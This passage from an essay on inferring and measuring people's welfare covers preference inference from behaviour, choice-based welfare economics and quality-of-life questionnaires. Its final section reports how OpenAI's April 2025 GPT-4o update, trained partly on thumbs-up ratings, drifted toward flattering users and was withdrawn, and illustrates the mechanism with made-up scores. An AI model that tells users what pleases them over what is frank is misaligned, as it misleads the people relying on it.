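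For more than half a century, economists have inferred what is good for people from what they choose. When someone chooses tea over coffee, economists say she has revealed a preference for tea, and they count tea as better for her. The utilities in the smoking example could come from choices like this. Companies make a similar assumption when they train chat assistants on the answers that users prefer.

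People sometimes choose badly. They sign contracts they haven't understood and eat things they later wish they hadn't. A learner that assumed every choice was good for the person who made it would count these mistakes as benefits. To exclude the mistakes, it would have to identify them, and that seems to require already knowing what is good for the person.

### Cake, salad and the reversed goal

Suppose Nadia chooses cake over salad for lunch. She may have wanted cake, or she may have wanted salad and given in to temptation. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers goals from behaviour, usually assume that people pursue their goals well apart from random mistakes. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what an observer could infer without that assumption.

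They describe a person by a reward function and a planner. The reward function R gives a number for how much she wants each action in each situation. The planner p, which includes all her skill and biases, turns those numbers into behaviour. A planner and a reward function fit her behaviour π when p(R) = π. All four pairs below fit Nadia's lunch.

| Value of cake to her | Value of salad to her | How she chooses |
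|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Takes what she values more |
| 0 | 1 | Tries to take what she values more, but gives in to anything sweet |
| −1 | 0 | Takes what she values less |
| 0 | 0 | Takes cake, whatever she values |

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. The proof takes one line, because for any behaviour π there is a planner that ignores the reward function and produces π, like the one in the last row.

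Watching Nadia for longer wouldn't help, because the theorem already allows the observer to know what she would do in every possible situation. Suppose she orders salad whenever she has to order a day ahead, and takes cake whenever she chooses at the counter. Two friends both predict every lunch correctly but disagree about what she wants. One says she wants to eat healthily but can't resist cake when she sees it. The other says she wants cake, and orders salad in advance because it makes her feel virtuous.

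Suppose Nadia values cake at 1 and salad at −1, or the other way round, and a helper buying her lunch doesn't know which. If he always brings cake, he could leave her 2 points worse off than if he had brought salad. If he tosses a coin, she loses 1 point on average in either case, and no other strategy has a better worst case. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a general result of this kind. Without assumptions about the planner, for any strategy the helper uses, there is some reward function on which he falls short by at least half the largest possible amount.

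### Why the simplest explanation may be the wrong one

Several theories often fit the same data, and scientists usually prefer the simplest. We might expect this preference to rule out the theory that people choose the option they value less, since that seems a strange way to choose.

Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner p and a reward function R. They defined the reverse of a planner, −p, as one that flips the sign of any reward function before pursuing it. If p and R fit someone's behaviour, so do −p and −R, because the two reversals cancel out. A program for the reversed pair needs only a few extra instructions, so the two programs are about the same length. Simplicity therefore can't distinguish someone who wants cake and chooses well from someone who hates cake and always chooses the option she likes least.

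They also proved that some useless explanations are among the simplest. One is that Nadia wants nothing and just behaves as she does. Another is that her only goal is to do exactly what she does at each moment, which makes her perfectly rational. The proofs assume the explanations are written in a reasonable programming language, since a language could be designed to give any chosen explanation a one-letter name.

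Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the explanation people would find reasonable is more complicated than the useless ones. They support this with informal arguments but have not proved it. A reasonable account of someone's biases would need a lot of detail, such as why an irrelevant number affects what she will pay for chocolate more than what she will pay for wine. Judgements about what is rational also vary between cultures, and even with the order of the questions.

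A critic could object that the same arguments would count against physics. Physicists explain events by laws and starting conditions, and someone could always propose a "law" that merely lists everything that happens, yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics. If Nadia's behaviour really does come from goals and habits of thought, the reasonable account of her might also be the shortest way to generate that behaviour, however long the account is. This objection to the conjecture seems fair, but it doesn't affect the reversed goal. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that in physics we could use either of two theories that always make the same predictions. With Nadia, two such explanations can lead a helper to bring different lunches.

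Knowing how a person reasoned, as well as what she chose, might help show what she wants. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a very strong hand at poker, but Bob is betting as if he had the only hand that could beat it. Alice matches his bet, and two different lines of reasoning could have led her to do so. If she wants his money, she has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. If she is in love with him and wants to flatter him by losing, she has taken his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. An observer who could read her reasoning as a computer program might see whether it used the cards or Bob's confidence. But a brain has no labels like those in a program, and even with a program, the observer would have to trust that the labels meant what they seemed to mean.

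### Assumptions that break the tie

People regularly judge each other's goals and mistakes, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions and argue that nobody could learn them from observation alone.

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) responds to the impossibility result by trying two assumptions. One is that people are close to rational. The algorithm starts with a planner that pursues goals perfectly, finds the goal that best fits the behaviour, and then adjusts the planner and the goal together. The other is that the observer already knows what people want in some tasks. The algorithm learns from those tasks how people go wrong, and applies this to tasks where their goals are unknown. For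 example, an observer might watch Nadia play a game for money, find that she grabs small prizes when they are in view, and conclude that she does the same with cake.

Assuming that people are close to rational rules out the possibility that Nadia hates cake and always chooses the opposite of what she wants. This assumption is modest, like telling a learner that living is usually better than dying. But it doesn't settle the argument between her friends, who both think she is fairly rational and disagree only about whether she makes her mistake at the counter or when she orders ahead. The known tasks might settle it, but only if someone knows what she wants in the game and that she makes the same kind of mistake at lunch.

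*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) makes the weaker assumption that people start out choosing badly but improve with experience. In one version, the person's average shortfall from the best fixed strategy shrinks towards zero. The paper proves guarantees for some ways of inferring goals and shows that none is possible for others. The assumption would fit someone who is new to a canteen and hasn't tasted everything yet, but not someone who makes the same mistake every day for years.

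If an observer knows what kind of mistake a person makes, the mistake can help the observer infer what she wants. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a small reward nearby and a larger one farther away, beyond a hole. A rational person always goes round the hole to the larger reward, so an observer can't tell whether the small one was worth anything to her. A short-sighted person goes for the small reward if it has any value to her, so her choice shows whether it does. In the paper's simulations, several kinds of irrationality made goals easier to infer than perfect rationality did.

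Experiments can also help. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) considers users with confirmation bias, who give too much weight to evidence for what they already believe. No amount of observation can separate such a user's bias from her preferences, but a series of trials with no reward can. However, the result holds for a specified kind of bias, so the researchers have already decided what form the error takes.

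In practice, programmers often add their own assumptions without noticing. In a 2020 talk, Armstrong described a programmer whose clickbait filter removes an article. The programmer says the article obviously isn't clickbait and fixes the "bug". Armstrong argued that the programmer has put some of his own values into the filter, and that this tends to work because people's values are so similar. Armstrong hoped that a small set of assumptions would be enough for a system to use existing psychological research on biases, and guessed that the first 2 per cent of the work might be the hardest.

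### Keeping every choice except the misinformed ones

The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel avoid looking for hidden goals. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, define what is better for someone directly by what she chooses. Option x is unambiguously chosen over option y, written x P\* y, if and only if

y is not in C(X, d), for every situation (X, d) in G that offers both x and y.

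Here X is the set of options, and d covers conditions that may affect the choice but don't matter when evaluating it, such as the layout of a menu. C(X, d) is the set of options the person is willing to choose in that situation. G is the set of situations in which her choices count as evidence about her welfare. In plain words, x is better for her than y if she never takes y when she could have x.

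Suppose Nadia is allergic to peanuts, and the canteen always offers cake, salad and soup.

| Situation | Nadia's choice |
|---|---|
| Orders the day before | Salad |
| At the counter, with correct labels | Salad |
| At the counter, with a label wrongly listing peanuts in the salad | Cake |

She never takes soup, so both cake and salad are better for her than soup. Neither cake nor salad is better than the other, because she sometimes takes each. But when she took the cake, she thought the salad would make her ill. Bernheim and Rangel would remove that situation from G because she was wrong about her options. Salad is then better for her than cake.

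On their definition, a mistake is a choice made in a suspect situation that conflicts with the person's choices in sound ones. Their example is American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left, and are sometimes killed by traffic from the right. When these visitors notice the traffic, they wait for it to pass, so their own choices are enough to show that stepping out was a mistake.

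This method leaves some conflicts unresolved. If Nadia takes cake at the counter because it smells good, even when the labels are correct, she hasn't misunderstood anything. Some economists would trust the choice she makes in advance, when nothing is tempting her, while others would trust the one she makes at the counter, when she can best appreciate the cake. Bernheim and Rangel think her choices alone can't settle this, so they would count both choices and accept that neither lunch is better for her than the other.

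She could instead choose which of her choices should count. But she would also make that choice at a particular time and in a particular mood, and someone could ask why it should be decisive. Bernheim and Rangel see "no logical stopping point" to choices about choices, and this is another form of the regress in the circularity objection.

### Whether a choice can be defective without being bad

The method answers the objection only if economists can identify defective choices without first deciding what is good for the chooser. They can do this for the wrongly labelled salad by comparing what Nadia believed was in it, which they could learn by asking her, with what was actually in it. In Bernheim and Rangel's own example, someone chooses one option when the description is spoken and another when part of it is written. If the room was too dark to read in, the choice after the spoken description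 is the better guide, whatever the options were.

Other cases are harder because nobody knows everything about their options. Nadia doesn't know which farm grew the lettuce or how hot the oven was. If any gap in her knowledge disqualified a choice, none of her choices would count. A reasonable test is to tell her the missing fact and see whether she chooses differently. This test still relies only on her choices, but the result may depend on how someone tells her. A photograph of a blocked artery next to the cake might put her off without correcting any false belief, and someone would have to decide whether she had learned something or was merely disgusted.

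Addiction is another hard case. Bernheim and Rangel argue from neuroscience that repeated use of an addictive drug disrupts the brain system that learns which cues go with which rewards, so they would disregard choices that an addict makes in the presence of those cues. Calling this a malfunction assumes that the system is for predicting rewards, but researchers can at least compare its predictions with what happens. Parfit's imaginary drug is more difficult because a user who knows that it gives no pleasure but will satisfy his craving isn't misinformed. He may have refused the drug before he was addicted, but an economist using this method would have no reason to prefer that choice to the one he makes every morning.

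Sometimes nearly all of a person's choices are suspect, as when the person has severe dementia or is a very young child. Bernheim and Rangel suggest using the choices of similar people whose decision-making is sound, matched partly by how they respond emotionally to events. This seems sensible, but it relies on evidence about feelings as well as choices.

So economists can often establish that someone was misinformed without taking a view on what is good for her, but not that she was tempted or short-sighted. To say that Nadia cares too much about the next ten minutes, someone has to judge how much she should care.

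### The inner rational agent

In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) criticise economists who treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct the preferences people would have acted on if they had reasoned correctly. They argue that these economists picture a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, which distorts the agent's wishes before the person acts on them.

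Suppose Nadia takes whichever dish is at the front of the display. An economist might try to remove the effect of position to find out which dish she really prefers. But the dishes have to be placed somewhere, and she may have no preference that doesn't depend on where they are. If so, she hasn't made a reasoning error for the economist to correct, and he has invented the "purified" preference he attributes to her.

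Bernheim and Rangel have an answer to this, because they don't claim to recover a preference from behind the choices. They hold that choices are a proper guide "because they are choices, not because they reflect something else". If Nadia takes the front dish while fully understanding her options, they conclude only that neither dish is better for her. They can also discard misinformed choices without appealing to an inner agent, because when the label was wrong, Nadia wasn't choosing between cake and the salad that was actually there.

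Bernheim later repeated that the framework defines welfare by choice rather than by well-being or underlying objectives, but in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* he wrote that he no longer fully agreed with all his earlier positions. Other defenders keep the idea of a corrected preference. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* argues that this idea can survive the objection about inner agents and four others.

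But a drawback of defining welfare by choice is that the measure can't be wrong, as with Bridgman's definitions of temperature. If Nadia's informed choices define what is good for her, nobody can sensibly ask whether those choices are good for her. Yet the question seems to make sense. A man who gives a kidney to a stranger may fully understand the risks and still choose what is worse for him, because he cares about the stranger's welfare as well as his own.

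### What people would choose and what they think would make them happier

One way to test choices as a proxy for welfare is to compare them with another measure. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) surveyed 2,699 people: 1,066 patients in a Denver doctor's waiting room, a representative sample of 1,000 American adults and 633 Cornell students. They used 13 imaginary decisions. One was between a job that paid $80,000 a year and allowed seven and a half hours of sleep and a job that paid $140,000 and allowed six. Most people said both which job they would choose and which would give them a happier life, though some answered only one question.

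The two answers agreed 83 per cent of the time on average. The table gives the students' answers for five decisions, leaving out students who expected to be equally happy either way.

| Decision | Same answer to both questions | Happier with the first, would choose the second | Happier with the second, would choose the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple or orange | 95% | 3% | 2% |
| Visiting family or saving the fare | 83% | 12% | 5% |
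| More sleep or more income | 75% | 23% | 1% |
| Sociable college or selective college | 75% | 22% | 3% |
| Following a passion or a practical career | 62% | 35% | 3% |

If the disagreements were careless mistakes, we would expect them to go in both directions about equally often. They did for apples and oranges, which Benjamin and colleagues had included as a check on their method, but in the other decisions they went mostly one way. In all seven decisions between money and something else, people were more likely to choose the money than to expect it to make them happier. Agreement also tended to be lowest in the decisions modelled on important ones in students' lives.

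The students also rated how each option would affect 11 other parts of their lives. Among students who expected the same happiness from an option, those who expected it to bring more purpose, more control over their lives, a happier family or higher social status were more likely to choose it. Expected happiness was by far the best single predictor. It accounted for 38 per cent of the variation in choices across all the decisions, and adding the other 11 ratings raised this only to 41 per cent. But for the choice between a passion and a practical career, adding those ratings raised the figure from 24 to 37 per cent.

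Asking the same person both questions may have exaggerated the disagreement, since the average gap was about two thirds as large when different people answered them. A more basic limitation is that nobody took either job. Benjamin and colleagues compared imagined choices with predicted happiness, and a false belief about what a job is like would probably affect both answers in the same way. The 83 per cent agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if errors in the two measures were independent.

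The disagreements can be read in the same two ways as Nadia's lunch. A student who picks the practical career may want happiness but choose poorly, or may be choosing well because they want something besides happiness. Benjamin and colleagues note that economists often take choice as the standard of welfare, while psychologists often take experienced happiness. They also note that some researchers have classed disagreements like these as mistakes. The survey can't show which standard is right.

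Only 7 per cent of the students said that any such disagreement in their answers was a mistake, although 23 per cent thought they would regret one. Many explained that they were weighing their own happiness against that of family and friends, or against long-term success. But students who misjudged what was good for them might well give the same explanations. In 28 per cent of the cases where Benjamin and colleagues asked, people said they would want to choose differently from how they expected to choose. Purpose, control, family and status remained important when the researchers left those cases out, so weak willpower doesn't explain their importance.

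In a pilot question, students chose between a world with the political and economic freedoms that women have gained and a world without them. Some students chose the world in which they expected to be less happy, and significantly more of these students chose the world with the freedoms than the one without. A hedonist and a desire theorist would predict the same choice but could explain it differently. The hedonist could say that the students who gave up happiness for the freedoms were choosing what was right or fair rather than what was good for themselves. The desire theorist could say that living in a freer world was part of what these students wanted from life, and so part of their welfare.

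## Quality-of-life questionnaires: revising the measure and the concept together

Researchers can also ask people how their lives are going. On several theories, a person's feelings and judgements about her own life are part of her welfare, whereas a premature heartbeat or a choice between two jobs is at best a sign of it. Chang thinks scientists improved a rough standard of temperature by using it. If people can do the same with a standard of welfare, we are most likely to find them doing it with questionnaires.

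Medical researchers usually speak of "quality of life", meaning roughly the parts of welfare that illness and treatment can affect. Answers to quality-of-life questionnaires can have large consequences. The philosopher Leah McClimans notes in *Measurement and Meaning in Health-Related Quality of Life Research* that the FDA can approve a cancer drug that doesn't prolong life if it improves patients' quality of life.

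### How a questionnaire passes its tests

The Satisfaction with Life Scale, which the psychologist Ed Diener and three colleagues published in 1985, has five statements, such as "I am satisfied with my life". People mark how far they agree with each one on a seven-point scale. Psychologists use construct validation to show that such a questionnaire measures what it is supposed to measure. A construct is something they can't observe directly, such as satisfaction or intelligence.

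According to *Is Construct Validation Valid?* (Alexandrova and Haybron 2016), researchers usually define the construct, write the questions, and then test whether the answers show the expected patterns. For the Satisfaction with Life Scale, the first test was whether people's answers to the five statements rose and fell together. A single underlying dimension could account for 66 per cent of the variation in the answers, and Diener and colleagues concluded that all five statements measured the same thing. This shows that the answers vary together, but not what the statements measure, since answers to five statements on another subject might well have varied together too.

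The researchers next compared people's satisfaction scores with their scores on other questionnaires. As they had expected, the correlation was strong for questionnaires that ask for a judgement about one's life and weaker for those about mood or self-esteem. Interviewers also rated 53 elderly people in Illinois, and these ratings had a correlation of 0.43 with the satisfaction scores. The scores therefore accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation in the ratings, which is adequate by the standards of the field.

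But the interviewers had rated how active the people remained and how far they directed their own learning. To count the correlation as evidence for the scale, the researchers had to assume that active, curious old people are usually more satisfied with their lives. That is plausible, but a contented man who sat in his garden all day would have lowered the correlation even if he had judged his own satisfaction correctly.

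According to Alexandrova and Haybron, researchers implicitly treat a measure as valid to the extent that it meets three conditions:

- A plausible theory of the construct inspired the measure.
- The pattern of people's answers suggests that they are responding to the construct.
- The scores vary with other things in ways that fit what researchers already know.

If the scores don't fit what researchers expected, they can change the questions, the theory or the expectation, whichever makes the three more coherent as a whole. None of them is a foundation for the others. Alexandrova and Haybron think this is sound in principle, and compare it with how physicists settled what temperature was while working out how to measure it.

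The procedure can turn up errors. *Measurement Scepticism, Construct Validation, and Methodology of Well-Being Theorising* (Lange and Grünbaum 2023) recounts some well-known experiments in which people reported being more satisfied with their lives if they had just found a dime, or if a disabled person was in the room. Researchers didn't need a theory of welfare to see this was a problem, because nobody thinks a dime makes a whole life go noticeably better. Later replications found that most effects of this kind were small or absent, so the scale may be steadier than the experiments suggested.

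### When two accepted questionnaires disagree

A measure of welfare should presumably show some relation to income. But researchers hope to learn from the measure how closely the two are related, so they can't insist on a particular correlation beforehand. In practice they look for correlations that seem plausible, and Alexandrova and Haybron object that almost any correlation can seem plausible. Folk wisdom includes both the belief that money buys happiness and the belief that it doesn't.

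Their main example is that two kinds of survey question give different results. Some questions ask people to evaluate their lives as a whole, as Diener's scale does, and others ask how they have been feeling. In data from a global survey, life evaluations were more closely related to material prosperity, while feelings were more closely related to whether people had been treated with respect the day before, had friends to count on, had learned something new, and had chosen how to spend their time. Some researchers concluded that life evaluations are the better measure because they respond more to income, freedom and good government.

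That conclusion assumes that welfare depends heavily on income and government. If hedonism is right, perhaps it doesn't, and the weaker correlations are the correct ones. Good government might still matter greatly, but for reasons of justice. Regnault could reject mercury thermometers because they disagreed with each other, but both kinds of survey question pass the usual tests. More data would make the two sets of correlations more precise but wouldn't show which set a good measure should have.

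Alexandrova and Haybron also criticise how psychologists built a popular questionnaire on mood, the Positive and Negative Affect Schedule (PANAS). The psychologists began with a long list of English words for moods and used statistics to shorten it, stopping when a longer list would not have given appreciably different results. The final 20 words include "attentive", "alert" and "strong", but not joy, sadness, tranquillity or stress. Most people would think serenity matters more to a good life than alertness, but the psychologists could choose the words statistically without considering this.

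A defender could reply that the missing words do little harm if joyful people also tend to tick "enthusiastic". Doctors once made the same argument for counting premature heartbeats, and it has the same weakness here. A drug that made patients more alert but less serene could raise their scores while making them feel worse.

As a remedy, Alexandrova and Haybron propose a fourth condition, normative validity, which requires a measure to respect whatever makes its construct important for welfare. They know that philosophers disagree about what that is, but they ask researchers to discuss the question at least briefly whenever they validate a scale, and to count it against a measure if no theory of welfare makes its construct important. This rule would help to remove questions about alertness. It wouldn't settle whether to ask about feelings or about life as a whole, because a respectable theory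 supports each.

### Whether survey results can correct a theory of welfare

Experiments in thermometry changed people's ideas about temperature as well as their instruments. Lange and Grünbaum ask whether surveys could do the same for ideas about welfare. They imagine researchers who hold that a student's welfare consists in developing her talents and intellect, and who measure it by asking students how much they have discovered about themselves. The researchers expect high scorers to spend more time with friends and to suffer less from depression, but they spend less time with friends and are depressed as often as anyone else. A rival scale based on pleasant and unpleasant feelings fits the researchers' expectations much better.

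If welfare were like other things that psychologists study, this would be evidence that it consists in feelings and not in the development of talents. Many philosophers would say it isn't evidence of that. They can imagine a student who develops her talents and is miserable, so they already knew there could be one. They want to know how well her life is going, and finding out how many such students exist doesn't help with that. On their view, researchers can use a survey to learn how best to measure welfare once they know what it is, but not to learn what it is.

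Lange and Grünbaum call these positions methodological naturalism and non-naturalism, and argue that construct validation can answer only a sceptic who is a naturalist. Validation gives researchers confidence in a measure because both the questions and the theory behind them could have failed. If the theory was never at risk, the sceptic can still say that the scale measures something other than welfare. Researchers can always blame an awkward result on bad questions or unusual students, but if they did so every time, their theory would not have passed any test.

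Iteration worked for temperature, but the sceptic denies that welfare is enough like temperature for the comparison to hold. Lange and Grünbaum conclude that naturalism and non-naturalism each have a drawback. Naturalists let survey data decide a question about value, while non-naturalists have no scientific way to show that any questionnaire measures welfare.

Still, the non-naturalists can learn a good deal from surveys. Someone who is certain that welfare is pleasure may have false beliefs about what gives people pleasure, and she can correct them without changing her theory. Getting these causal beliefs right is a large part of learning what harms people.

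Alexandrova has suggested a way to bring theory and data closer together. As Lange and Grünbaum describe it, researchers would use theories of welfare for particular groups, such as children or cancer patients, instead of one theory for everybody. These theories could borrow from several general theories, would have to be measurable, and could be revised in light of data. Lange and Grünbaum reply that a convinced hedonist would accept only a hedonist theory of child welfare, so data could help her choose between hedonist theories but never lead her to any other kind.

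The reply seems logically right, but it may matter less in practice. People who disagree about the good life can often agree on what is bad for a toddler, just as they agree that cyanide is bad for people. A narrow theory lets researchers use that agreement without first settling their other disagreements.

### Patients who change their standards

McClimans worries instead that patients and researchers may not mean the same thing by the questions. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* gives the example "How difficult is it to walk up a flight of stairs?" To answer, a patient has to decide what counts as difficult. A runner with a sore knee and a man recovering from a stroke will probably decide differently, and the man may have decided differently before his stroke.

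Researchers call a change of this kind over time a response shift. Sawatzky, Kwon and colleagues (2021), in *Implications of response shift for micro-, meso-, and macro-level healthcare decision-making*, distinguish changes in a patient's internal standards, in her priorities, and in how she understands what is being measured. Any of these can make scores from two dates hard to compare, and they can also affect comparisons between people. In one study that Sawatzky and colleagues cite, women with breast cancer reported results as good as or better than those of healthy women, even for anxiety and depression.

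A change in standards is the easiest to correct for. Suppose a patient rates her energy as 6 out of 10 before an illness and 6 again afterwards. Researchers then ask her to re-rate her earlier energy by her current standards, and she gives it 8. They can conclude that her energy fell by 2 points and that her standards fell too, which hid the loss. The method's weakness is that she may remember her healthy days as better than they were.

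Sawatzky and colleagues report that a 2006 analysis of 19 studies using this method found generally small shifts. But a small average could hide large shifts in opposite directions. *Response shifting*, a review of interview research, points out that most statistical methods give results for a whole group, while interviews can show how individuals differ.

A change in priorities is harder to treat as an error. A hypothetical patient, Ruth, loves hill walking, but an illness leaves her barely able to walk. She spends more time with her family and comes to care about them much more than about the hills. The table shows her ratings out of 10 for walking and for family, and combines them in two ways. At first she gives the two equal weight, and later she gives family four times the weight of walking.

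| | Walking | Family | Combined, by her earlier priorities | Combined, by her later priorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the illness | 8 | 8 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| After the illness | 4 | 9 | 6.5 | 8.0 |

The illness lowered Ruth's quality of life by 1.5 points when judged by her earlier priorities, but made no difference when judged by her later ones. A learner that recorded only her overall answers would get 8 both times and class the illness as harmless.

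Even if Ruth confirmed every figure in the table, researchers still wouldn't know which column to use. A hedonist would set both columns aside and ask how Ruth feels. A desire theorist would have to choose between what she wanted then and what she wants now, and an objective list theorist might count the loss of walking as a harm to her even if she no longer misses it. Sawatzky and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in health policy, where officials have to reflect on what they mean by health before they can know whether to correct for response shift.

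When a doctor is treating one patient, the patient's later priorities often seem the better guide. Sawatzky and colleagues describe evidence that after epilepsy surgery, people come to give relatively less importance to worry about seizures and more to their social lives. A doctor who missed this change might prescribe a drug that prevented seizures but made it harder for the patient to see friends.

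*The Role of Response-Shift in Studies Assessing Quality of Life Outcomes* recounts that disabled people report a much better quality of life than others expect, a finding researchers have called the "disability paradox". It is a paradox only for someone who trusts the expectation more than the reports. In *Understanding Patients' Voices*, a review of McClimans's later book, Walker explains the example of people whose reported quality of life improves as they become less mobile. They may have found other things to do and enjoy, so that "quality of life" now means something different to them. McClimans takes such reports seriously, and would treat them as possibly true but open to question and have experts and patients discuss them.

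The research review *How do patient reported outcome measures (PROMs) support clinician-patient communication* found that filling in a questionnaire prompts patients to reflect on their health and can change how they think about their condition. Fahrenheit's vessel also affected what he was measuring, but he wanted the reading he would have got without that effect. With a questionnaire, the patient's answer may be better because the questions made her think harder about her life.

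### Deaf adults and cochlear implants

A cochlear implant picks up sound and stimulates the auditory nerve. Researchers expected it to do little for adults who had been deaf since before they learned to speak, because it would not enable them to understand speech. McClimans describes two studies from the University of Toronto that contradicted this. In one, 44 such adults had quality-of-life results close to those of people who had lost their hearing later in life. In the other, 66.7 per cent of participants were very satisfied with the implant and 93.3 per cent said they would go through the process again. They were more confident when lip-reading, more aware of their surroundings and more independent.

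The Toronto researchers revised their beliefs, as construct validation requires. They concluded that hearing matters to quality of life in more ways than they had thought, because even sounds that people couldn't make out as words had improved their lives.

Many deaf people would explain the same results differently. They see themselves as members of a community with its own language, jokes and history, not as people with a defect. On this view, deaf adults often lead isolated lives because schools taught them to speak, which they could do only poorly, and kept them away from other deaf people. They would say that if a little hearing makes life much easier, that shows how badly society treats people who have none. McClimans argues that construct validation can't decide between the two explanations, because both fit high scores after an implant.

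Part of the dispute is about causes, which researchers could in principle investigate by comparing how much implants help in places where sign language and deaf schools are common and in places where they are rare. If the benefit disappeared where deaf people had good support, the second explanation would become much more plausible. The Toronto figures can't show whether this happens. They also come from people who had wanted an implant, so they are weak evidence about deaf people who don't want one.

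Such a comparison would not settle another part of the dispute. Someone may hold that a deaf person's life lacks something without music or birdsong, however satisfied she is and however well society treats her. Dan Brock, a philosopher whom McClimans discusses, argues that some disabilities remain serious disadvantages even after society has made every reasonable adjustment. His critic Ron Amundson replies that nobody thinks men have a lower quality of life because they can't bear children.

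Some questionnaires have an answer to this built into their scoring. One that McClimans examines measures communication partly by how well people communicate by speech. A deaf woman who signed fluently to everyone she cared about would lose points on it, and an implant that helped her speak would raise her score even if she communicated with nobody new.

### Letting each patient define the measure

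Researchers can avoid imposing their own list by letting each patient write one. In a method called SEIQoL, patients name the areas of life that matter most to them, rate how each is going, and decide how much each should count. A deaf woman could leave out speech, and Ruth could leave out walking.

The manual calls the method self-validating, which McClimans thinks is a fault. Researchers can attribute any score, surprising or not, to the patient's individual view of life. No result could therefore show that the measure was wrong, just as Roxanne's daily checks could not have shown that her fuel gauge was wrong.

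The example in the thesis is a woman whose family had her genitals cut when she was a small child. The practice can cause infertility and pain during sex. She has never known anything else, her community regards the cutting as an honour, and she reports a high quality of life. McClimans doesn't think researchers should conclude that the practice did her no harm. People can adapt to a great deal, and girls who are cut often live in communities that deny them education and teach that women are impure.

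Like the deaf adults, the woman says she is content with a life that outsiders regard as damaged, which makes the comparison uncomfortable. Many readers will trust the deaf adults and doubt her. There are reasons to distinguish the two cases, such as the pain and the lack of any choice, but whoever interprets the scores has to supply those reasons.

### Whether revision without an end point is progress

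In *Measure Development and the Hermeneutic Task*, Cupples argues that researchers face the same circle in measuring quality of life as in measuring temperature, and that in both cases they work their way out of it by adjusting the theory and the measure to each other. Scientists could eventually standardise what "temperature" means, but Cupples agrees with McClimans that nobody can do this for quality of life, because patients bring their own experience to the questions and new situations keep raising new questions.

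Physicists still revise their standards, but when they redefined the kelvin in 2019, they chose a definition that kept ordinary temperature readings practically the same. A new definition of quality of life, by contrast, could reverse the verdict on Ruth's illness.

If the revisions never settle, we can reasonably doubt that they are improvements. Fumagalli (2022), in *A Reformed Division of Labor for the Science of Well-Being*, raises this doubt about the proposal that philosophical theories and survey data should correct each other until they fit. They can fit in more than one way, since some philosophers have combined psychological findings with the theory that welfare is getting what one prefers, and others with theories descended from Aristotle. Fumagalli finds no agreed criterion for choosing between the results. He also doubts that the method's success with temperature is much of a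 guide, because saying that someone has welfare partly means saying that she has something worth having.

Fahrenheit's loop would have led to the same reading wherever he started. But researchers who start from preferences and those who start from feelings may each spend decades making their views more coherent without moving any closer to agreement.

It is too early to be sure that researchers won't reconcile their different definitions of response shift and methods for detecting it. Rapkin and Schwartz (2021), in *What should progress in response-shift research look like?*, find it unsatisfying that this hasn't happened after 25 years, but physicists waited much longer for a theoretical definition of temperature.

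Revision can also remove errors without leading to a single end point. Clinicians' early epilepsy questionnaires asked about physical functioning, employment and seizure frequency. As Walker recounts, researchers working with people who had epilepsy found that these patients were more concerned about stigma and privacy. The clinicians had wanted to know how epilepsy affected people's lives, so by their own standard they had left out something important. Adding questions on stigma improved the questionnaires, whether or not anyone ever writes a final list.

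This suggests that revising a standard is progress, rather than mere change, if people who used the old standard would have reason, given what they were trying to find out, to accept the revision as a correction. The epilepsy questionnaires pass this test, and so does the discovery that implants help adults who have been deaf since early childhood, since both sides can accept that the recipients' lives improved. Replacing questions about life as a whole with questions about feelings doesn't pass, because someone who thinks welfare is a matter of judgement has no reason to regard that as a correction.

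By this test, questionnaires give some support to the view that welfare need not be specified before learning starts, because researchers began with flawed lists and found mistakes in them. But they found the mistake about epilepsy by talking to patients, not by collecting more scores. A learner that had used the clinicians' list as its effect variable could have gone on approving drugs that reduced seizures and kept people in work, however ashamed the patients felt, and none of its data would have been evidence against the list.

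## Chat assistants: user ratings and the idea of harm learned from text

The makers of chat assistants have already trained them on user ratings, a rough stand-in for what is good for people. Many assistants have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer. If users generally approve of answers that help them, an assistant could learn from the ratings what helps people, without anyone defining welfare. In April 2025 OpenAI added these ratings to the training of GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used, and had to withdraw the updated model within days.

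### The GPT-4o update

In this kind of training, a model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and the model becomes more likely to write answers like the ones that scored well. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, the company's written rules for its models. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. The company's early assessment was that the update had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

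Some made-up numbers show how a useful signal can do this. A man tells the assistant that he will quit his job tomorrow without a plan. A frank answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 with users, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 8. If w is the weight on users' ratings, then

score = (1 − w) × main signal + w × users' ratings.

With w at 0.2, the frank answer scores 7.4 and the flattering one 6.4. With w at 0.5, the frank answer scores 6.5 and the flattering one 7, so training now favours flattery, even though the scores from each signal haven't changed. The real update also changed other things, including how the model used its memory of earlier chats, so the ratings may not have been the only cause.

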